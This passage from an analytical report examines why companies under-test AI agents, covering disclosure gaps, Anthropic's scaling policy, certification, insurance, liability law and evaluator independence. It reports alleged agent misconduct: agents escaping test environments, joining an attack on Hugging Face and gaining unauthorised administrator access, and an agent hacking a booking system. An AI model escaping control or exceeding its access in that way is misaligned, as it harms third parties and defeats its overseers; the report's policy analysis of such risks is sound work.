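Running a test mainly provides information about one company's agent, while inventing a good test and showing that it predicts harm helps everyone who builds agents. A company that publishes its test gives rivals the benefit of the work, but if it keeps the test secret, outsiders can't repeat it and so have little reason to accept the results.

Suppose five companies would each gain $6 million from a shared test that costs $20 million to build. Together they would gain $30 million, so the test is worth building. A company that built it alone would lose $14 million, so none would. If all five split the cost, each would pay $4 million and come out $2 million ahead.

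The companies may still fail to agree. If only four paid, each would spend $5 million and come out $1 million ahead, while the fifth would gain $6 million without paying, so each would prefer to be the one that stays out. If two stayed out, the other three would each pay about $6.7 million and lose money. The companies could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless at least four join. No company would then have to pay for the test alone, but they could still spend a long time arguing over which one gets it free.

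The calculation also assumes that companies want the same test. A company whose agents would probably come last on a test might lose sales as a result, so it would have reason to argue for different tasks or a lower pass mark.

Industries have sometimes overcome this problem. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) cites American nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the industry created and paid for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private regulator that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. One operator's accident can turn the public against all of them, so every operator gains when the others are careful. A similar body for AI might greatly improve tests, but customers would learn little if the results stayed inside the industry.

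AI companies already cooperate a little on tests, as they did on Gray Swan's hijacking competition, and public bodies such as CAISI have supplied other shared tests. This is roughly what one would expect if no company gained enough from such work to do it all alone, although governments would have their own reasons to build tests anyway.

### The cost of being late

Testing takes time, and a rival may use that time to win customers. Askell and colleagues argue that being first helps a company because customers may find it troublesome to switch later, and because an early leader can secure scarce computer hardware, data and researchers before others do. If one company releases sooner by testing less, the rest fall behind and have reason to test less too. The companies may end up in much the same positions as if they had all tested thoroughly, but with riskier products. This is a collective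 action problem, in which everyone would do better by cooperating but each expects to gain by not doing so.

In the example of the $20 million programme, suppose that only $5 million of the cost is for the tests and the other $15 million is from customers lost to rivals during the delay. If the rivals had to wait as well, the company might lose none of those customers. The programme would then cost $5 million and save the company $10 million, so the company would run the tests even though it still bore only 20% of the harm.

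OpenAI described a hypothetical company under such pressure. Its engineers have built a very good image-recognition model but have not adequately checked how it performs in the real world, and the company knows that it lacks full testing standards. It fears that a competitor will reach the market first, so it releases the model and gambles that its limited tests were enough. Williams and Scurrell (2026) make a similar claim about real companies in *The Watchtower Imperative*. They argue that companies design their internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch, not to find as many failures as possible. They offer this as a diagnosis and have not measured how often it happens.

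Competition often pushes drug companies to hurry too, yet they keep testing. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and the market already make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In the earlier example's terms, those companies are above the break-even share.

The 2019 argument was meant to show both why companies might enter the race and how they could escape it. They would still compete, but each would take proper precautions because it expected the others to. This is more likely when companies trust one another, gain a lot if everyone is careful and lose a lot if nobody is. It also helps if a company loses little when a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself. Makers of USB connectors, for example, have almost nothing to gain by ignoring the standard, because their connectors would not fit most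 devices.

Agent testing is much less favourable to cooperation. An agent whose maker skipped safety tests still works with everyone's software, and neither customers nor rivals can easily see what the maker left out. Askell and colleagues recommend more openness and joint research, partly to give companies better reason to trust each other.

Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that being first may not be an advantage in AI. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers and regulators want, and some studies suggest that this often outweighs the benefits of an early start. If so, companies lose less by pausing to test. They describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

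### A bad result on record

Suppose a company's own tests show that its invoice assistant pays 1 forged bill in 200, and the company releases it anyway. A customer who loses money could use the test report to argue that the company knew of the danger, and regulators, journalists and competitors could use the report too. The report would not exist if the company had never run the tests. If the company expects a bad result to cost it $5 million on average, the break-even share in the earlier example rises from 40% to 50%.

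*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Serious safety problems persisted even though the industry complied with formal procedures. The research does not show, however, that anyone skipped a test for fear of a lawsuit.

Kierans and colleagues themselves think that companies gain from keeping good records, because a developer that documents careful work can reduce its exposure to liability, while one that tested nothing may have trouble showing that it took reasonable care. A record probably helps a company that fixed the faults it found and hurts one that left them unfixed. Companies therefore have the most reason to fear finding faults that they expect to be expensive to fix, which are often the ones outsiders most want them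 to find.

### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

The best overall evidence about testing comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which Staufer, Feng and colleagues published in February 2026. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents, then checked them against a set of criteria. An agent had to be able to pursue a broad goal with limited supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own and change things in its environment. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks, so the index leaves out agents that only write code or analyse legal documents. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from an important developer, for instance one worth at least $1 billion.

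Of the 30 agents that qualified, 12 were chat applications with tools, 5 worked mainly through a browser or other screen interface, and 13 automated work inside businesses. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each, 1,350 in all, using only public documents, websites and demonstrations. Each researcher specialised in certain kinds of information, and at least one other researcher checked every entry. They settled 37 disagreements by discussion. Companies then had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

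Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers checked eight safety-related fields for each agent and found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries. Claude Code had public information in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in only one.

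The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers wrote "None found" when they could find no public information, and "None" only when they had confirmed that something did not exist. They acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations, and their records stop at the end of 2025. The index is therefore better evidence that companies see little benefit in publishing safety results than that they see little benefit in testing. A company might publish nothing because it has no results, because the results are bad, or because its customers have never asked for them.

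Companies were more willing to publish scores that help sell a product. They had published capability benchmark results for nine of the agents, but Staufer and colleagues found that the same agents often lacked safety results. In an earlier edition of the index, fewer than 10% of developers provided information about safety evaluations, according to Center for AI Policy's *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* (2025). That edition covered 67 agents chosen by different criteria, so the two editions do not show whether disclosure has improved.

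### Why business software vendors mean something else by safety

The 13 business agents had the largest gaps, with no information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for the chat applications. Companies that sell these agents mostly define safety as data security and regulatory compliance. They publish certificates such as SOC 2, which comes from an outside audit of how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

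Software vendors probably pay for security audits because customers can check the resulting certificate. A bank's purchasing department knows what a SOC 2 report is and may refuse to buy software without one, so the vendor can expect to recover the cost of the audit. The vendor's rivals can't use its certificate and have to pay for their own. No comparable certificate covers how an AI agent behaves, so a vendor that paid for thorough tests would have little to show a purchasing department.

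The agents from HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, are an example. HubSpot has SOC 2 and other compliance documents, and says that an outside company has tested whether hackers could break into the software, but it does not publish the test's method or results. Some of its agents can start work automatically when a customer's data changes, and customers can let them act without approval. A customer can learn something useful from the compliance documents about whether HubSpot will leak its records, but almost nothing about how often an agent will do the wrong thing with those records.

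HubSpot's agents run on OpenAI's models, and nearly all the agents in the index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A vendor may reasonably think that the model's developer has already tested it. Even if it has, the developer does not know which tools the vendor will add. The vendor cannot inspect the model and does not know what every customer will connect it to. The customer can see how the agent is set up in its own office but usually has the least expertise. Each may therefore assume that another has dealt with the danger.

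When several companies share the work, each also has less reason to pay for tests. In the $20 million programme, suppose the model developer, the vendor and the customer would each bear 15% of the harm. Together they would bear 45% and save $22.5 million by testing. Separately, each would save only $7.5 million, so none of them would pay for the tests. Staufer and colleagues describe a similar spread of responsibility, in which no single company is clearly accountable, and warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure buyers.

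### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has given a rare public account of how competition affects a company's safety commitments. In September 2023 it published a policy that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

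Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the new approach to "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the most careless companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

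The commitments that remain depend on what rivals do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its leading competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot match their safeguards. Anthropic makes no such promise if a competitor close behind lacks good safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

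This is close to what Askell and colleagues predicted. They noted that a company with a long lead has less reason to give up safety for speed, and that companies will take more precautions if they expect others to do the same.

However, the change is ambiguous evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so no rival had forced it to give up a pause. The company also has an interest in presenting a weaker promise as a response to others' behaviour. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always allowed for revision if competitors did not adopt similar commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, though it was no longer obliged to.

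Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had more to do with the tests. It said it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold in the policy. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

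The lack of good tests therefore made cooperation harder. Anthropic had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act as well, but its own uncertainty left it with a weak case. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. A company in that position could reasonably drop an unconditional promise even if it cared a great deal about safety and had no fear of losing sales.

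### The companies that do test

The obvious reply is that the leading AI companies already do a lot of testing. Anthropic supported the laboratory trial, built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for incidents. OpenAI publishes long system cards and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The makers of 18 of the 30 agents in the index run programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, and some of these programmes offer rewards. Anthropic says it introduced its stricter safeguards at "reasonable costs", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. Companies therefore seem to be copying one another's precautions rather than racing to abandon them.

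This reply disproves the crude claim that companies gain nothing from testing. A large developer has a reputation to protect and may expect new laws if its agents cause a scandal. Many of its employees care about safety for its own sake. For some dangers, the developer may well bear more than 40% of the harm.

A company that bears part of the harm could still test too little. Suppose the $20 million programme cuts the chance of the $1 billion harm by 5 percentage points, and a second $20 million programme would cut it by 3 more. The second programme would prevent $30 million of harm on average, so society would gain $10 million from it. A company that bears half of the harm would save an average of $25 million from the first programme and $15 million from the second, so it would pay for only the first. Outsiders who saw it spend $20 million on safety might wrongly conclude that it had reason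 to do enough. The externality therefore remains, although it is probably smaller for a famous developer than for an obscure one.

The reply is stronger against the claims about delay and bad results. Companies have held back products despite competition, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published findings that embarrassed them, so neither the harm from delay nor the fear of a bad record always decides what a company does. But these companies chose when to wait and what to publish. Anthropic's change of policy suggests that even a company willing to accept some disadvantages alone may not promise to accept much larger ones.

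Spending on internal tests does little to solve the other two problems. Customers still cannot easily compare developers' system cards, because each company picks its own tests. Companies also still have reason to wait for someone else to build a shared test and gather evidence that it predicts harm. A company can spend most of its testing budget on deciding whether to release its next model without helping to create an accepted test.

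The reply also applies to only a few companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave the most information about safety in the index, but many businesses will buy their agents from vendors that build on another company's model. Those vendors still usually offer a data security certificate as their evidence of safety.

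## The case that buyers, insurers and courts will make companies test

No general law makes American software vendors get a SOC 2 report, but large customers ask for one, and some people expect the same to happen with agents. They think companies gain little from safety tests today mainly because the market is young. As it matures, they expect customers to learn what to ask for, insurers to charge more for untested agents, and courts to make companies pay for accidents that a test would have prevented, so governments would not have to require testing.

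In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI to fire. They write that Benjamin Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives", meaning insurance that rewarded safer building practices and punished reckless ones. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and Trout was consulting for it, so all three had a commercial interest in the idea. Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has sued several AI companies, looks to the courts instead. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, he describes "complete political gridlock in Washington" and argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to rein in AI.

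### Certificates that customers ask for

In the invented market for invoice assistants described earlier, a firm would pay $1,000 a month for a safe assistant but only $800 for one it couldn't judge, and a safe one cost $850 to supply. If the firm trusted a certificate of safety, the maker could charge up to $1,000. Selling safe assistants would then be profitable again, as long as the certificate added less than $150 a month per customer to the maker's costs. Vendors without a certificate could still sell, but buyers would assume their assistants were unsafe and offer $600.

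Certifiers have noticed the opportunity. On 14 October 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI) launched three AI assurance schemes (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*).

- The first covers biometric systems that EU law classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely or recognise emotions. BSI reviews the technical documents, the maker's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. This is a pilot, because BSI does not yet have the official status it needs to issue the formal certificate.
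- The second tests finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and summarising tools. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of abuse.
- The third examines how well a company identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product, using guidance from NIST and an international standard.

None of the three, as described, tests what an agent does. The second comes closest because it covers the customer's own data, instructions and safeguards as well as the model. But it scores only text, so it would miss an invoice assistant that summarises a forged bill perfectly and then pays it.

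BSI cites a survey by the polling company FocalData in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. BSI sells that kind of validation, and answering a survey doesn't commit a business leader to paying for it. BSI's own research found that only a quarter of business leaders had a formal programme for governing AI, and that 28% knew what data sources their AI models used, so many buyers are evidently not asking difficult questions yet.

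AIUC-1, a scheme that AIUC launched in 2025, does cover agents. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, says it is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". It has more than 50 requirements, covering dangers such as hijacking and unauthorised actions. AIUC tests the agent in about 5,000 simulated situations, including attempts to persuade it to ignore its restrictions and to extract private data. According to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, AI systems help run and analyse these tests, but people do the final check. An outside auditor collects evidence about the vendor's controls. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, announced in February that it was the first to do this, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers a similar audit.

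AIUC tests a certified agent again every quarter, which partly addresses the problem of outdated results. Buyers still have to read the certificate carefully because, as Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools. A certificate for an assistant that only reads invoices would give buyers very little information about a version that can pay them.

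### How an insurer could reward a tested agent

A customer may never learn to read such a certificate, but an insurer that covers the agent's mistakes has a financial reason to. According to the Institute for Law & AI, insurers can influence a company they cover by requiring it to meet a safety standard, charging it less for safer practices, auditing it, and refusing claims if it breaks the policy's terms.

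Suppose an untested invoice assistant has a 2% chance each year of causing a $200,000 loss, and one that has passed a good test has a 1% chance. Before the insurer's costs and profit are added, a year's insurance should be $4,000 (2% of $200,000) for the untested assistant and $2,000 for the tested one. If the vendor has 500 customers, passing the test saves them a total of $1 million a year, and the vendor can charge them part of that to pay for the test, even if none of them understands how it works.

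Agent benchmarks most lack evidence that systems that pass them do less harm in use, and insurance could also supply that. Customers report losses to claim the money, so nobody has to search hundreds of thousands of tasks to find them. At the rates in the example, an insurer with about 2,300 policies for tested agents and as many for untested ones would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, at the usual 5% significance level. The insurer would miss losses that customers never noticed, and customers with tested agents might lose less partly because they are more careful in other ways. Even so, this seems the most promising part of the argument.

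A few such policies exist. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), a February press release, announced cover for ElevenLabs voice agents that had passed AIUC-1. The policy would pay, for instance, if an agent gave a customer incorrect information. Another start-up, Harbor, entered the field in October, according to Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026). The first AIUC-1 policy is less than a year old, so there can't yet be much evidence about whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

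Most of the insurance industry has instead been moving toward excluding AI. Older policies often cover AI by accident because they don't exclude it, which insurers call silent coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wordings many insurers use, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy, another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The insurer Berkley had already introduced a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans.

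Nobody knew in July how many insurers would adopt the new wordings. Joe Lam, who helped write them, said that without exclusions insurers "might just walk away from the risk". Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would cover AI for an extra premium instead. The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers who explicitly address AI exclude it more often than they cover it.

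A blanket exclusion gives a vendor no reason to test, because it removes cover for tested and untested agents alike. It could still encourage testing indirectly, if customers who lose their cover look for a specialist policy that comes with a test.

### Pricing losses that have hardly happened yet

Insurers exclude agents partly because they can't price the risk. A policy's price depends on how often losses happen and how large they are. A car insurer can estimate both from millions of old claims. For agents, the incident registry mentioned earlier has only 81 records of real harm from a generative AI system's own action, and it doesn't count the tasks that went well.

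The growth of AI litigation gives insurers limited help in estimating how often an agent will pay a thief. Insurance Journal reports a study by the insurance broker Gallagher in which AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But McMullin says most of the litigation has been about matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination.

Insurers will eventually have enough data to see the difference for common losses, but rare losses require far more. If the untested agent caused a loss once in 10,000 policy-years and the tested one half as often, the insurer would need about 470,000 policies of each kind to have the same chance of seeing the difference within a year. By the time it had that many, vendors would probably have replaced the models several times.

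Losses that happen together are a separate problem for insurers. Imagine an insurer that covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. It expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than about $13 million, so it can operate safely with modest reserves. But suppose all the firms use the same model, and one flaw hits them all at once in one year out of 100. The insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion when the flaw hits.

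*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report published by GovAI, warns that dependence on a few model developers could cause losses of this kind. It also argues that agents' capabilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability, which makes incidents more severe. It is still fairly hopeful, concluding that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates on areas such as incident data and standards. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* also treats the lack of data as the first problem to fix, and recommends that governments license the organisations that would verify safety. So even people who favour insurance often don't expect insurers to manage without help.

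### What a court would ask

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers harm as a result. American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company should take a precaution if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the chance of the harm it would prevent and $L$ is the size of that harm. The $20 million test programme described earlier prevented $50 million of harm on average, so a company that skipped it would be negligent by this formula.

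A negligence rule can give a company a reason to test even if it could not pay for the full harm. Suppose the programme cuts the chance of harm from 8% to 3%, and the company can lose at most the $300 million it is worth. If it had to pay after every accident, the programme would save it 0.05 × $300 million, or $15 million, which is less than the programme costs. But under a negligence rule, a company that took reasonable care pays nothing even if an accident happens. Testing therefore removes the whole 8% risk of paying, which saves the company 0.08 × $300 million, or $24 million. That is more than the programme costs, so the company runs the tests.

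This works only if the company can predict which tests a court will consider reasonable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, tells Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to make AI companies pay regardless of fault, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful. Victims would have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while nobody agrees on what careful companies do. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

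A recognised test would make it easier for both sides to argue their case. A company that had run it could show a jury the results, and one that hadn't would have to explain why, though the jury could still find either way. An AI company also can't safely defend itself by saying that its rivals don't test either. In 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time. Hand, who wrote that decision too, reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

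Connecticut has gone further in giving tests legal weight. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the state may approve up to five independent verification organisations in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates would be voluntary and would help a company in court without protecting it completely.

### Defective products and small print

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts developed it for physical goods and have often hesitated to apply it to software, but that may be changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for the purpose of product liability claims and allowed those claims to proceed. But when the complaint is about a product's design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable safer design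 was available, which is similar to asking whether the manufacturer was careful.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Axios reports that the directive will make it easier for people to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Sellers can't use a contract to avoid liability under it. If an agent permanently deleted a family's photographs, the family could have a claim.

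But neither version would do much to help a firm whose assistant pays a forged bill. The directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data. American product liability law generally leaves purely financial losses to the contract between buyer and seller.

Software contracts usually favour the seller. Sellers traditionally supply the product "as is", disclaim promises about how well it works, and limit what they will pay if it causes a loss, often to the fees from the past 12 months. Under that limit, a firm that pays $1,000 a month could recover at most $12,000, or 6%, of a $200,000 loss. A large bank can negotiate a higher limit and demand test results, but a small firm generally can't, so insurance probably matters more to the small firm than the courts do.

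### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the way it had tested its agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about both. It calls July's attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

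The state also alleges that agents attacked databases containing code, gained access to foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

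The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

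California's suit against OpenAI is a strong example for people who trust existing law. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, used the state's public nuisance statute, which dates from 1872, instead of waiting for a new one about agents. "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple", he said in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

The penalties alone would not deter a large company. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, and an order to change how OpenAI tests could cost much more. It is too early to credit the suit with improving testing. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators in the same week, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments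 under a voluntary White House accord.

### The argument against early mandates

If commercial and legal pressure to test is building anyway, a law that requires particular tests now could make things worse by locking in an immature test. Suppose lawmakers had required agents in 2024 to resist the published AgentDojo attacks at least 85% of the time. The agent that CAISI examined would have passed, even though new attacks written for it worked 81% of the time. Developers would have had to keep passing the old test until lawmakers replaced it, whereas an insurer losing money on certified agents could change its requirements at the next renewal.

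A mandate could also favour large firms. A compulsory test that costs $2 million would use up 20% of a year's revenue at a start-up that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% at a developer that earns $20 billion. The start-up's most dangerous product might be an assistant that pays bills of up to £500. If the start-up closed, customers would have fewer agents to choose from, and the developers of the most powerful systems would have less competition.

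Both points are stronger objections to a badly written law than to laws in general. A regulator can update a test, and a law can exempt small companies or agents that can't do much harm. Private certificates have similar faults. A start-up that needs AIUC-1 to sell to banks has to pay for it whatever its size, and purchasing departments may keep asking for a familiar certificate long after attackers have learned to beat its tests. But a vendor can refuse to buy a bad certificate and look for customers who don't require it, while it can't opt out of a bad law that way.

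History only partly supports the view that buyers, insurers and courts will make companies test. An opinion piece in Futurescot claims that the technology industry has accepted responsibility for safety only when new laws or high-profile lawsuits forced it to. That may be too sweeping, since software vendors do buy security audits to satisfy customers. But if the claim is roughly right, courts are likely to matter more than buyers.

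### The losses this route covers and the losses it misses

Buyers, insurers and courts are best at dealing with mistakes that are fairly common, moderately expensive and quickly noticed by a paying customer, such as a support agent quoting the wrong refund policy. The customer complains, the company knows which agent said it, the insurer can estimate the cost, and within a few years there should be enough claims to show whether a test predicts them. The invoice assistant's mistakes also fit this description, provided somebody notices the missing money and the firm has insurance or a decent contract.

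Liability gives companies less reason to test when it is hard to prove what caused the harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get them into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user, the company that deployed the agent, the model's developer and the cloud provider might blame one another. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says courts don't always need to look inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. The EU directive also lets a court presume a defect, or a link between defect and harm, if the claimant shows it is likely and complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

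Neither answer fully deals with a missing test, because a victim may have to show that the test would have prevented the accident. In the example above, the programme would have prevented 5 out of every 8 accidents, so it probably would have prevented any given one. If it had instead cut the chance of an accident from 12% to 7%, it would still have been worth running, but it would have prevented only 5 out of every 12. A victim couldn't then show that it would more likely than not have prevented their accident, so the company could skip the programme and often pay nothing.

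A company's contract terms don't bind someone who never agreed to them, so Hugging Face could sue OpenAI without its damages being limited to 12 months' fees. But many people outside the contract lose too little to justify paying a lawyer. The volunteer who refused malicious code from an agent in the British institute's tests lost little more than some time. A state can sue on behalf of such people, as California has, but it will probably do so only after a scandal.

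The suit against OpenAI also seems likely to make companies more afraid of finding and recording faults, since the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. But missing or hiding faults is risky too. California accuses OpenAI of missing the signs and withholding information, and an insurer may refuse to pay a customer who hid a known fault. A certificate that helps in court, as in Connecticut, gives companies another reason to look. How well these incentives work will depend on whether companies that find and fix faults usually end up better off than those that never look, and there are too few cases about agents to tell.

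Pressure from buyers, insurers and courts works least well for disasters, because an agent that shut down a power grid could do more harm than its developer could ever pay for, and insurers have no past claims from which to price the risk. The AI Frontiers essay proposes making insurance mandatory, so that an insurer with its own money at risk would decide what testing to demand. This would still be a mandate, though the law wouldn't specify a particular test, and it would help only up to the amount that insurers were willing to cover. For losses above that, CSIS suggests a federal backstop like the one for American nuclear power, where reactor owners buy private insurance and share further losses among themselves up to a legal limit. A backstop would get victims paid, but if the public covered everything above $5 billion, a $50 billion disaster would cost the developer no more than a $5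 billion one.

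## Whether a test can be trusted when the tested company sets its terms

An insurer that charges less for a tested agent, or a court that gives weight to a certificate, relies on whoever did the testing. For the most capable models, the tester is either the developer or an outside evaluator working on terms the developer accepted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate those terms.

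A developer can use its power over a test's terms without falsifying anything. It can choose the evaluator, limit the time for testing, restrict what the evaluator sees and control what the evaluator publishes.

Suppose three evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of passing a flawed invoice assistant. If the vendor hires one of them, the assistant will probably fail. If the vendor quietly hires all three and publishes only the best report, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Even though each evaluator reports honestly, a reader who sees only the favourable report will be misled.

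An evaluator needs enough time because, by the rule of three, it takes 3,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 0.1%. An evaluator who can run and check 150 simulated bills a day needs 20 days for that. In four days, the evaluator can check only 600 bills, so even a perfect record rules out only failure rates above 0.5%.

Restricted access can leave some questions unanswered. An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't check how often it misbehaved in training, or whether the developer's monitors detected it. A developer that controls publication can also withhold the evidence for a conclusion, so that readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

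Developers often have good reasons for these restrictions, such as launch dates, trade secrets, and the danger of publishing a working method for making a pathogen. A restriction therefore isn't evidence of bad faith, but it still makes a clean report less reassuring.

### Four days instead of twenty

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

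The 20-day figure comes from evaluators, who naturally want more time, and SecureBio helped write the standard. Some narrow tests may need less. But the shortage had a real effect, because SecureBio cut its own work to fit the time available. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

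The investigation of the Hugging Face breach was short too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had two days on site at OpenAI at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

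Even so, the investigators learned a lot about how hundreds of agents had joined the attack. A few days can be enough to find a serious failure when people already know roughly where to look. But a few days is much less useful for showing that there are no other failures, which is what a customer wants to know before a release.

### What evaluators disclose under AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It consists of conditions for an evaluation and a checklist for reporting whether the evaluator met them. SecureBio groups AEF-1's main requirements under access and resources, conflicts of interest, freedom of analysis, openness about methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

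One condition is that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Another is that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Evaluators must disclose any equity stakes that the developer's competitors hold in them, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

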